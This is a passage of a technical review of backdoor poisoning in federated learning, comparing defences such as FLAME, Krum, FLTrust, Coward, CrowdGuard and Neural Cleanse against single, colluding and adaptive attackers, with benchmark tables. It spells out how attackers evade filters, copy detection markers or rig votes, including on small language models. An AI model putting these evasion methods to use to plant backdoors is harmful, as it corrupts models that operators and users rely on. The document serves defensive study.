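FLAME's clipping limit adjusts to each round. Several attackers can still evade FLAME if each makes a change small enough to stay within the main group of updates. Fenaux and colleagues consider this its main weakness, because its noise works best when few clients are malicious.

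FoolsGold relies on almost the opposite assumption. It treats similarity as suspicious, because clients that one person controls are likely to send similar updates, while honest clients with different data are not. For each client, it looks for the closest match in direction among the others:

$$d_i = \min_{j \ne i}\,\big(1 - \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j)\big)$$

The smaller $d_i$ is, the less weight the client receives. A lone attacker can keep full weight because it has no accomplice sending similar updates. Several attackers who repeat the same attack on similar data should be the easiest for FoolsGold to detect. If their triggers, targets or data differ enough, their updates may be too different for FoolsGold to link, as happened with the split trigger in *DBA*. Updates from independent attackers would probably be just as dissimilar.

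FLTrust compares clients with the server instead of with one another. The server keeps a small clean dataset and trains its own update $\Delta_0$ on it in every round. It gives each client a trust score $T_i$, rescales the client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$, and takes a weighted average:

$$T_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

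Attackers cannot change one another's trust scores, even if they are in the majority. But each attacker with a positive score increases the attackers' combined share of the total weight. A malicious client that trains mostly on correctly labelled data may well get a positive score, because its update can point partly in the same direction as the server's. The rule also needs clean data that represents the clients' data, which the operator may not have.

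### What BackFed found

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *BackFed*, a benchmark that runs many of these attacks and rules under the same conditions. They first looked through the published code for earlier attacks and found serious mistakes:

- Most of the attacks add the trigger after the program has normalised the image, whereas a real attacker has to put it on the original picture.
- The code for A3FL, which adjusts its trigger during training, let pixel values range from −2 to 2, although Dao and colleagues say that only 0 to 1 is possible. The attack became much weaker once they corrected this.
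- The code for an attack called 3DFed miscalculated distances in DeepSight, a defence that inspects client models, and so made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious updates.
- Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training seldom changes, used the same dataset to train the backdoor and to test it.

Some published evidence that an attack defeats a defence may therefore come partly from programming errors. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their own code may contain errors too.

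In their CIFAR-10 tests, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and an attacker controlled ten of the 100. The client data was moderately uneven. The attack lasted 300 rounds, starting after the model had converged, and malicious clients poisoned 20 of the 64 images in every batch. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 of those rounds. In the last column, the malicious clients took part in only one round and used model replacement.

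| Rule | Complete trigger, ordinary updates | Split trigger, ordinary updates | Complete trigger, scaled updates in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 37.8% | 99.4% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 75.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | Not reported |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | 100.0% |
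| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | Not reported |

Clipping and the trimmed mean stopped model replacement almost completely. Against attackers who sent ordinary updates round after round, clipping helped only a little with the complete trigger, and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging. Dao and colleagues explain that these rules don't remove lightly poisoned updates because they differ too little from honest clients' updates.

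Krum, by contrast, handled ordinary updates well but failed against the scaled ones, which were far from the honest updates and close to one another. The worked example showed the same weakness, which can appear only when several attackers take part in the same round. The failure also depends on the task, since Krum kept the ASR of the scaled attack at 0.6% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

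The Multi-Krum result is too favourable because Dao and colleagues supplied the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would know. Even with this information, only 26% of the updates Multi-Krum rejected on FEMNIST were malicious when the attackers used the complete trigger, compared with 83% on CIFAR-10.

FoolsGold did worse than no defence when the attackers used the complete trigger. It penalises clients that send similar updates, but each malicious client had its own data, which would have made their updates less alike, and a round contained only one of them on average. It also penalises honest clients whose updates happen to be similar. In runs without attackers, final accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 73.3% with clipping, 68.2% with Krum, 54.1% with the median and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

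Small differences from plain averaging in the table may not mean much. Dao and colleagues show that the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round, affects how fast a backdoor takes hold and how fast it fades. The complete-trigger backdoor stayed above 50% ASR for 263 rounds after the attack with plain averaging, but for only 20 with the trimmed mean. That looks like the effect of a lower server learning rate, though nobody has tested this explanation.

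Dao and colleagues also conclude that the split trigger is weak when the server samples clients at random, because its pieces then arrive in different rounds. Random sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since Lian and colleagues also sampled at random and found almost no difference on CIFAR-10 without a defence.

IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger against the model, reached an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 against every rule in the table. Its trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update, so much of its success comes from weaknesses that the model has even without poisoning and that no filter on updates can remove.

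All of these results are for attackers who control 10% of the clients, so they do not show how quickly each rule gets worse as more attackers join.

### Uneven client data

Most of these filters treat unusual updates as suspicious, but when client data is uneven, honest updates look unusual too. Uneven data also lets attackers move the combined update further. If the honest values in the median example were twice as far apart, each attacker would shift the median twice as far.

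In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences, including FLAME, FoolsGold and FLTrust, on five image datasets and a set of loan records. In the default setting, the server sampled 25 of 100 clients per round, and attackers controlled 30% of the clients and used a split trigger. They counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate fell below 20% and clean accuracy fell by no more than 3%.

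A Dirichlet distribution set the mix of classes on each client, with a smaller parameter $\alpha$ making the data more uneven. On CIFAR-10, FLAME succeeded at an $\alpha$ of 0.5 but had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.9% at 0.1. In finer tests, it began to fail below about 0.4. FoolsGold succeeded when clients differed only in image noise or in the amount of data. When their classes differed, the ASR rose above 92% because the malicious clients also had different classes and no longer resembled one another.

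FLTrust generally did badly, with an ASR above 92%. It usually caught only 45% to 55% of the malicious clients, about as many as random guessing would catch. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the server's clean data and the clients' data. FLTrust did better in Lian and colleagues' runs, but only four of the 100 clients in those runs were attackers.

Ye and colleagues found that a defence in this setting generally succeeded only if it identified more than 95% of the malicious clients. With 30% of the clients malicious, a round of 25 includes seven or eight of them on average, so even a filter that catches 90% lets through about three malicious updates every four rounds.

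Attackers can make detection harder by poisoning less of their data or training on it fewer times per round. When each client had only two classes, FoolsGold failed against attackers who poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded against those who poisoned 40%. FLAME failed when malicious clients made one pass over their data per round but succeeded when they made three or more. A defender who tests only aggressive attackers will therefore overestimate how well these filters work.

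How well the defences work also depends on the task. Nearly all of the nine defences failed on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more images and greater variety. One of them, FLShield, failed there even when every client had a similar mix of data.

In the most extreme case, each honest client has images of only one class, and each malicious client has unusual images that it has labelled as the target class, so every client uses a single label. The server cannot see the images, so it cannot tell which labels are wrong. Eight of the nine defences failed this test. The ninth, FoolsGold, succeeded because the malicious clients had similar data and sent similar updates, but an attacker could avoid this similarity by adding a little random noise to each update.

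Ye and colleagues still recommend FLAME and two other filters for mildly uneven data. The BackFed results are a reason for caution. At an $\alpha$ of 0.5, where FLAME succeeded for Ye and colleagues, it left an attack success rate of 84% in BackFed. In rounds that contained an attacker, only 4% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, compared with about 15% if it had rejected updates at random.

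The number of attackers may explain part of the disagreement. BackFed averaged one malicious client per round, while Ye and colleagues had seven or eight. Yue and colleagues found that HDBSCAN tends to group malicious updates with honest ones when few are malicious, but they tested FreqFed, a related filter, against a different kind of attack. If FLAME has the same weakness, a test with many attackers could make it look more effective than it would be against one or two. This explanation is still a guess, because the BackFed and Ye studies also differ in their triggers and training schedules.

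### An attacker who knows the rule

None of the attackers in those tests designed their updates around a particular defence. Fenaux and colleagues instead assumed a worst-case adaptive attacker that knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. Very few real attackers could know this much, so the results are closer to an upper limit on the danger than a forecast.

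The attack depends on the rule. Against clipping, the attacker scales each malicious update to exactly the maximum length. Against Krum, it starts with the update it would like to send, $w_m$, and moves towards the average honest update, $w_b$, only as far as it has to:

$$w_m' = \alpha w_m + (1-\alpha) w_b$$

The attacker runs Krum with different values of $\alpha$ to find the largest one for which Krum still selects the malicious update. If the attacker controls several clients, they all send the same update, which lowers that update's Krum score further. Against FLAME, the attacker trains the malicious model so that its update stays close in direction to the honest group's and is large enough to still have an effect after clipping.

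Fenaux and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table shows how many of the 20 had to be malicious and the attack success rate (ASR) they achieved.

| Rule | Malicious clients needed | ASR | Malicious clients needed after adding fine-tuning | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | More than 8 | 13.7% |
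| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | More than 8 | 35.5% |

The Multi-Metrics filter combines three distance measures and keeps the best-scoring 30% of updates. With eight malicious clients, every rule without fine-tuning had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98%. Krum and clipping had already failed against one malicious client, so planning for more would not have helped them here.

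The last two columns show the defence that Fenaux and colleagues proposed in reply. They argue that filters catch updates that differ a lot from the honest ones, while fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors that change the model only slightly. An attacker can therefore evade either defence alone, by making small changes to pass a filter or large ones to survive fine-tuning. If the server uses both, the attacker needs a change that is small enough to pass the filter but too large for fine-tuning to undo, and no such change exists if the two defences overlap in the changes they stop.

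The server therefore fine-tunes the filtered model on 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training set, with a limit on the size of each training step. With FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics as the filter, the attacker could not defeat this combination even when controlling eight of the 20 clients. All three combinations also worked on handwritten digits and on moderately uneven data. Clipping and the median of means failed even with fine-tuning, probably because they let part of every malicious update through.

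These results are promising, but "unbroken" somewhat overstates them. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if it keeps the ASR below 50%, and with Multi-Metrics more than a third of triggered images still received the target label. The three best combinations had clean accuracy of 75% to 80%, compared with 83% to 85% for the undefended model.

The attack on the combined defence may also be weaker than it looks. Fenaux and colleagues reason that the best attack against the filter must also be the best against the filter plus fine-tuning, because both defences depend on how far the malicious updates are from the honest ones. But whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning may depend on more than distance. An attacker might find a small change that is hard to undo. Neurotoxin tries something similar, and the combined defence kept its ASR below 4%, but that attack did not adapt to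 the defence. A stronger test would use an attack optimised against the filter and fine-tuning together.

The operator also needs clean images, which Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting from public datasets, volunteers or a trusted client. Dao and colleagues consider such data incompatible with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, so they left it out of their benchmark. Whether this objection applies depends on the project. A consortium of hospitals could probably agree on a small shared set more easily than a keyboard app could collect its users' messages.

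### Attackers who use different methods

In all of these tests, the malicious clients belong to one attacker. Yue and colleagues came closer to testing independent attackers by splitting the malicious clients into two equal groups that used different methods in the same round. One group used Neurotoxin, while the other sent the average honest update with its direction reversed, which damages the model without planting a backdoor.

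FreqFed transforms client updates into frequencies and then clusters them with HDBSCAN, as FLAME does. It withstood each attack method when all the malicious clients used the same one, but failed when the two groups used different methods together, because the two kinds of malicious update disrupted the clustering. Mixing methods did not always help the attackers. Balance, which compares client updates with the server's own, lost more accuracy to Neurotoxin alone than to Neurotoxin combined with another attack.

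Yue and colleagues measured the loss of test accuracy but not the ASR, so their experiment shows that a mixture can break a filter but not how many backdoors would get through. In one version of the remedy they propose, the server runs several rules in each round and keeps the result with the lowest error on 100 clean examples. This is a poor way to choose between rules when the attacker wants a backdoor, because a backdoored model can also do very well on clean examples.

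### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation prevents the server from using most of these rules because it reveals only the sum of the updates. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, the median needs every client's value for each parameter, and FLAME, FoolsGold and FLTrust need the direction of each update. If ten clipped updates add up to a vector of length 4, for example, the server cannot determine whether four attackers pushed in the same direction or ten honest clients partly agreed.

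Operators can still enforce clipping under secure aggregation. Fenaux and colleagues note that a client can show its update is within the length limit with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true. The server can also add noise to the total. In the worked example, the server can therefore limit each client to 0.1, but it cannot look for the four clients that add up to 0.4. Clipping and noise alone protect fairly well against model replacement but poorly against several patient attackers. Operators who also want a filter must give up some privacy or find a protocol that can compute the filter on encrypted updates.

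### Language models

The three 2025 studies provide little evidence about how these rules would protect a language model. Ye and colleagues used images and loan records, and Fenaux and colleagues used only images and suggest text as future work. Dao and colleagues attacked two small text models but report no results with a defence.

The attacks targeted two models. One predicted the next word in Reddit comments, with 83,293 authors as clients, and the attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The other classified tweets as positive or negative. In both cases, attackers controlled 10% of the clients and used model replacement for 200 rounds. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds after it ended.

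Clipping would be the obvious defence to try first on text, because it worked well against model replacement on images. The filters' performance is harder to predict, because people write about different things in different styles, so honest updates may vary even more than they do for photographs. Both models had fewer than 20 million parameters, far fewer than the language models that companies now fine-tune. Yue and colleagues mention a study by Han and colleagues of attacks and defences in federated training of large language models. All of the experiments in this section rely on a central server. In decentralised training, where participants exchange updates directly, each participant would have to apply a rule to the few updates it receives.

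## Testing each client's model for backdoor behaviour

Uneven data defeats many filters because an honest client with unusual photographs can send an update that looks as odd as an attacker's. A server that receives each update separately can instead run the client's model and check its behaviour. The server doesn't have the trigger, so it can't test for the backdoor directly. In BackdoorIndicator and Coward, it instead plants a harmless rule, called a marker here, in the shared model before the clients train it, then checks how each client's training affected the marker. In CrowdGuard, the clients inspect one another's models.

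### Coexistence and collision

Both markers depend on how learning a second backdoor affects one the model has already learned. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) uses coexistence, in which a new backdoor helps preserve an earlier one with the same target label. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses collision, in which a new backdoor with a different target tends to erase the earlier one.

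To demonstrate collision, Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label slightly warped images as class 1, then trained it to label images containing a pixel pattern as class 0. The warp's attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily during the second stage, but it fell much less when that stage used only clean images.

The two effects may have the same cause. Images with different triggers tend to fall in the same region of the network's feature space, as in the infighting between independent attackers. Training that links this region to one label supports every backdoor with that label and overwrites backdoors with other labels.

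### How BackdoorIndicator works

1. The server collects images unrelated to the clients' task, such as handwritten characters when the clients classify photographs. It gives each image a random label from the clients' classes and trains the current model on them.
2. The clients receive this model and train it as usual.
3. The server runs each returned model on the marker images and calculates the accuracy separately for each label.
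4. If the accuracy for any label exceeds a threshold, 95% in Li and colleagues' tests, the server flags the client and treats that label as the attacker's probable target.

The marker includes every label, so the server doesn't have to guess the target. But networks often assign unfamiliar images to a class with high confidence. If an honest client's model classifies nearly every handwritten character as a frog, it will score close to 100% on the characters that the server labelled "frog", and the server will flag it. Li and colleagues found that planting random labels makes this bias stronger and less stable from round to round.

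### How Coward works

1. The server takes 1,000 unrelated images and gives each kind a fixed label. For example, every handwritten zero becomes an "airplane".
2. It warps a fifth of the images slightly and labels all the warped ones as class 8, the marker's target.
3. It trains the current model $w^t$ briefly on both sets, with a penalty for moving too far from $w^t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{server}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed labels}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{marker}} + \lambda \lVert w - w^t \rVert_2$$

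4. The clients train the marked model as usual.
5. The server runs each returned model on the warped images and discards any client whose model labels fewer than 5% of them as class 8.

A model biased towards one class usually still keeps the marker, because the warp has its own strong link to class 8. In the tests, most honest clients' models recognised more than half of the warped images, while the attacker's model recognised almost none.

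The server also has to swap in a separate set of running averages for the marker images in the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the data passing through. Without the swap, honest clients had trouble keeping the marker. Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and many language models have no such layers, so it is unclear whether the method would work on them.

### Detection rates with one attacker

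Li and Dai report that BackdoorIndicator consistently outperformed the defences they compared it with. The figures below come from Li and colleagues, who tested it as a competitor to their own method. They used 100 clients, ten per round, and the attack lasted 200 rounds. CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Client data | BackdoorIndicator: attackers caught | Honest clients flagged | Coward: attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
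|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mildly uneven | 97.5% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very uneven | 93.0% | 31.0% | 99.0% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mildly uneven | 95.0% | 47.0% | 98.0% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Very uneven | 76.0% | 43.6% | 98.0% | 8.6% |
| EMNIST | Mildly uneven | 99.0% | 57.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| EMNIST | Very uneven | 96.0% | 45.6% | 98.0% | 8.3% |

Both methods handle uneven data much better than FLAME, which detected 62% of attackers on very uneven CIFAR-10 data and less than 10% on the other two datasets.

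Even Coward's low false-alarm rate matters when attackers are rare. If one client in 100 is malicious and the rate stays at 3.9%, the server will flag about four honest clients for every attacker. That is tolerable if flagged clients miss only one round, but banning them on this evidence would be unfair. Class 8 was also a favourable choice of marker target. When Li and colleagues tried nine targets, class 8 had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 4.0%, while class 9 had 17.8% and the average was about 9%.

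A high detection rate doesn't guarantee a low ASR. Against Chameleon, an attack designed to make backdoors last, Coward caught more of the malicious models on CIFAR-10 than BackdoorIndicator did (94.5% vs. 87.0%) but left a higher ASR (26.1% vs. 8.4%). Against Neurotoxin, Coward caught 99.5% and left an ASR of 4.1%, while BackdoorIndicator caught 52.5% and left an ASR of 79.1%.

### Several attackers in one round

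Li and colleagues then raised the share of attackers to between 30% and 70%. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Attackers | Share | BackdoorIndicator: caught | ASR | Coward: caught | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger and target | 30% | 99.2% | 11.1% | 100% | 9.9% |
| Same trigger and target | 70% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Split trigger, same target | 30% | 98.2% | 10.1% | 100% | 9.7% |
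| Split trigger, same target | 70% | 98.8% | 11.9% | 100% | 10.3% |
| Independent, different backdoors | 30% | 97.8% | 11.0% | 98.7% | 10.1% |
| Independent, different backdoors | 50% | 93.7% | 32.6% | 98.5% | 10.1% |
| Independent, different backdoors | 70% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 86.2% | 24.7% |

An ASR of about 10% here probably means no backdoor works. When Li and colleagues tested a single attacker with a plain spot as the trigger, the lowest ASRs were about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, as we would expect if the researchers included images already in the target class. In the Neurotoxin test, which used a fainter trigger, the ASR could fall to about 4%.

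The same experiment also compared colluding and independent attackers in equal numbers, which most studies of filters do not do. With 30% of clients malicious, FLAME caught every attacker when they all used the same trigger and target, but only 55% of them when they were independent. The attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 86.5% as a result. With FoolsGold it rose from 9.7% to 88.6%, and with Multi-Krum it stayed at about 10%.

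The markers are less sensitive to this difference because the server tests each model separately. All the clients in a round start from the same marked model, so one attacker can't change another's result in that round. Li and colleagues conclude that detection doesn't depend on the number of attackers and describe Coward as catching more than 99% throughout, but their results for independent attackers contradict both statements.

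Attackers can still help one another across rounds, because any backdoor that gets through carries over in the shared model. With 70% of clients using the same attack, BackdoorIndicator missed only 0.6% of malicious models, or about eight out of 1,400. Missing all seven attackers in a single round would account for most of those eight. Li and colleagues suggest that a temporary failure lets many attackers reinforce the backdoor quickly, and that the marker may then help preserve it.

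A simpler explanation for Coward's drop to 86.2% may be that it missed the same attacker in every round. If seven attackers with different targets took part each time, Coward would then have caught 85.7% of them. If the missed attacker succeeded completely while the other six stayed at 10%, the average ASR would be about 23%. Both numbers are close to the reported ones. An attacker targeting class 8 could produce this pattern, but this is a guess because Li and colleagues don't give results for each attacker.

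### Attackers who match or copy the marker

Coexistence implies that Coward should miss an attacker whose target class is the same as the marker's, because that attacker's training would help preserve the marker. Li and colleagues didn't test this. When they varied the marker's target, it was always one of classes 1 to 9, while the attacker's was always class 0. With ten classes, an attacker who picks a target at random has a 10% chance of matching the marker's. If seven independent attackers pick seven different targets, the chance that one of them matches is 70%.

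Coward was tested against an attacker that copies the marker. The attacker guesses the marker's target and plants a similar marker alongside its backdoor, to keep its accuracy high on the server's check. When it changed its guess every five rounds, Coward still caught 99.5% of the attacker's models. When it changed its guess every round, Coward caught 62.5%, and the ASR of the shared model reached 22.9%.

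Lucky guesses can't explain both results. The attacker should guess right about one time in ten, however often it changes its guess, but it escaped detection 37.5% of the time in one test and 0.5% in the other. Until someone explains the difference, it is hard to say how safe Coward is against copying.

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker that copies the marker weakens its own backdoor, because the two collide. The ASR on the attacker's own model did fall, from 98.9% to 73.9%. However, Li and colleagues designed the attack in *Infighting in the Dark* to prevent this kind of collision, and the tests of Coward didn't include it. An attacker could also avoid guessing by recording the received model's outputs on a batch of unrelated images, then training its backdoor while keeping those outputs the same. Nobody has reported testing this against Coward.

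Using both kinds of marker would probably close some of these gaps. An attacker who preserves a marker to pass Coward's test risks failing BackdoorIndicator's, which flags models that preserve one too well. *Coward* suggests combining the two effects and changing the marker between rounds or clients, but leaves both ideas to future work.

### CrowdGuard

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) inspect models using the clients' own data instead of markers. They argue that a backdoor must change some of the calculations in the layers before the answer, even if it doesn't change the model's answers to clean images. The inspection takes place in secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that the machine's owner can't read. Each side can verify which program an enclave is running before sending a model there.

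1. The server's enclave sends all of the round's client models to an enclave on each client.
2. Each client's enclave runs those models and the current shared model on the client's data, and records the output of every layer.
3. For each layer, it measures how far a model's output has moved from the shared model's output. It expresses this as a ratio $r$, using the client's own model as the reference, and exaggerates the difference with the score $\operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2$.
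4. It averages the scores for each label, then compresses them to one number per model. If statistical tests find that the numbers above and below the median are spread differently, it splits the models into two clusters and marks the smaller one as suspicious. It repeats this until the tests find nothing more.
5. The client votes on every model, always approving its own. The server groups the clients' lists of votes into two clusters, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common list in the larger one.

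Repeating the fourth step lets the enclave remove one attacker's models and then look for another's. Rieger and colleagues tested this by having half of the malicious clients plant one backdoor and the other half plant another, with a different trigger and target. CrowdGuard caught every malicious model and flagged no honest ones. It did equally well against attackers who kept their parameters close to the shared model's, and in nearly all the other tests, including one with 49 malicious clients out of 100.

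Perfect scores across so many settings don't show where the method begins to fail. The one exception was the first round of training from random parameters. Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the rates in their results table mean it rejected every one.

### Colluding voters

The enclaves keep the models confidential and prevent a malicious client from altering the program, but the client can still cast a dishonest vote by giving the program false data. Rieger and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than half of the clients in each round are malicious.

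The defence depends heavily on the honest voters. Suppose nine of 20 clients collude. One submits a backdoored model, scaled up enough to implant the backdoor without the others' help. The other eight train honestly, and all nine supply data that leads their enclaves to approve every model. If the 11 honest clients vote correctly, they reject only the backdoored model. The server keeps their votes, which form the larger cluster, and the attack fails.

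Now suppose three of the honest clients have rare data and also reject the same four honest models by mistake. Their votes differ from those of the other honest clients on four models, while the colluders' votes differ on only one. The server would probably put the three in their own cluster and discard it. Nine of the remaining 17 clients are colluders, so their list is the most common and the server accepts the backdoored model. A simple majority vote would have rejected that model, because 11 of the 20 clients voted against it.

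Rieger and colleagues chose clustering over a simple majority vote because, with 49% of clients malicious, one honest client's mistake about a backdoored model can tip the majority. Both clustering and majority voting can fail when colluders make up nearly half of the clients and honest clients make mistakes, though Rieger and colleagues report that such mistakes are rare. The colluders would also have to find data that makes the enclave's program produce the votes they want.

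If colluders gain a majority, they can approve their own models and expel honest clients. Random sampling can give them a majority even when they control far fewer than half of all clients. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 20 each round, colluders have at least 11 votes in about 0.8% of rounds, so their chance of getting a majority at least once in 100 rounds is about 57%. With 20 malicious clients, that chance is under 1%. A consortium avoids this risk if every member votes in every round and fewer than half are malicious.

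Independent attackers should be less dangerous as voters than colluding ones. Each wants to approve its own model but gains nothing by approving a rival's, so their dishonest votes are less likely to agree. This too is an inference from the voting rule, not an experimental result.

### What each method needs

CrowdGuard's main drawback is that every client has to download and run every model. Checking 20 models in an enclave took 29.5 seconds per client, which seems practical for a group of hospitals. But the number of model transfers per round rises from about 400 with 20 clients to about 10,000 with 100.

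BackdoorIndicator and Coward need far less from the clients, but the server must see each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. Their spare data is easy to find because it doesn't have to resemble the clients' data. Coward worked even with random noise, though it then flagged 12.7% of honest clients on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.4% for BackdoorIndicator.

FLIP builds the defence into honest clients' training instead of testing clients' models. Each honest client searches the shared model for patterns that could act as triggers, adds them to its own data while keeping the correct labels, and trains the model to ignore them. Malicious clients can skip this step, so FLIP depends on honest clients having enough influence on the shared model to undo the backdoors. Several attackers with different triggers would presumably make that harder, since the honest clients would have to find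 a pattern close to each trigger.

| Method | Access to individual models | Spare data | Trusted hardware | Help from clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator | The server needs each one | Images unrelated to the task | None | Ordinary training only |
| Coward | The server needs each one | About 1,000 unrelated images | None | Ordinary training only |
| CrowdGuard | Only the enclaves see them | None, as clients use their own | On the server and the clients that vote | An honest majority of voters in each round |
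| FLIP | Not needed for the clients' hardening | None, as clients use their own | None | Extra training by enough honest clients |

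## Inspecting and repairing a finished model

A buyer of a trained model usually receives only its parameters, so it can't screen the training data or client updates. The buyer can run the model on any input, examine each layer's output and change the parameters, and often has a few hundred correctly labelled examples. Inspection methods use this access and these examples to look for a backdoor, and repair methods use them to remove it. If there were several attackers, finding or removing one backdoor may leave the others in place.

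### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known inspection method, measures how much of an image has to change for the model to assign it to each class, and looks for a class that needs unusually little change. Making a clean model label every road sign "speed limit" would take large changes to the images, but in a model with the BadNets backdoor a small yellow square is enough.

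A candidate trigger consists of a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For each class $t$, the buyer searches for the pattern and mask that minimise

$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first part is the loss, which falls as the model $f$ assigns more of the altered images to class $t$. The second is the size of the mask, roughly the number of pixels it covers. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

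The buyer then compares the mask sizes. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the sizes and their own median, and each class gets an anomaly index:

$$A_t = \frac{\big|\,|m_t| - \text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

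Wang and colleagues tested six models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, each with one backdoor. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The search is slow when there are many classes. Searching a model that recognised 1,283 people took 5.2 hours, which they cut to 1.3 by running the full search on only the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the rest.

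### A ten-class example

The median is a useful baseline only when most classes are clean. The table gives made-up mask sizes for a ten-class model, with the attacked classes listed first.

| Attacked classes | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 78, 80, 84, 86, 88, 90, 92, 95, 100 | 87 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 86, 88, 90, 92, 95, 100 | 87 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
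| 5 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 88, 90, 92, 95, 100 | 51 | 39.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 88, 90, 92, 95 | 14.5 | 4 | 0.8 |

With one attacked class, the first mask is 77 below the median, which gives an index of 77 divided by 1.4826 × 6, or about 8.7, above the threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse still flags all four attacked classes in the second row. With five, the median falls between the small and large masks, every class is about equally far from it, and the model passes. With six, most masks are small, so the median is small too. The four clean classes now have indices between 12 and 14, but Neural Cleanse ignores unusually large masks, so it doesn't flag them.

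A buyer who read the list of sizes would probably notice the two groups, so the whole list is worth reading as well as the final verdict.

Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are clean because an attacker who infected many of them would risk detection. That is reasonable for one attacker, but six independent attackers could infect six classes without any of them taking that risk. The assumption is most likely to fail when a model has few classes. In the German traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes, attackers would need 22 different targets to infect more than half.

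Several attackers may also choose the same target class. Neural Cleanse reconstructs only one trigger per class, so it may correctly flag the class without revealing how many triggers lead to it. A buyer who trains the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger could easily leave the others working.

### Missed triggers and false alarms

Neural Cleanse can fail long before half the classes are infected. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested it against hidden multi-trigger attacks on CIFAR-10. The highest anomaly index was 1.65 when the triggers had several targets and 0.81 when they had one, compared with 1.32 for a clean model. The single-target backdoored model therefore appeared less suspicious than the clean one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the multi-target attack used three target classes, and Neural Cleanse failed to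 reconstruct the triggers for two of them.

This may be because the method measures how much of the image a trigger covers. A faint pattern spread across the whole picture is hard to see but needs a large mask. The six simultaneous attacks that Alex and colleagues planted in a traffic-sign model also got past Neural Cleanse, though six targets are far fewer than half of the model's 43 classes.

Some clean classes have small masks too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse could reconstruct a nearly perfect trigger for a clean class. One reconstructed CIFAR-10 trigger looked like an aeroplane, and the model classified it as "airplane". Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in the large face-recognition model. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 of the 1,283, would be flagged by chance. However, no class was flagged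 in the clean version of that model, so the similarity between 23 and 29 may be a coincidence.

The index measures only how unusual a class's mask is, and a clean class can have an unusually small mask too. A high index therefore doesn't give the probability that a model has a backdoor, although *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) interprets an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95%, and Wang and colleagues similarly treat an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7%. A low index does not prove that a model is clean either, and cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no practical inspection can detect.

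### Four kinds of repair

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor may try to repair the model. Most repair methods don't require knowing the trigger, so in principle they could remove several backdoors at once.

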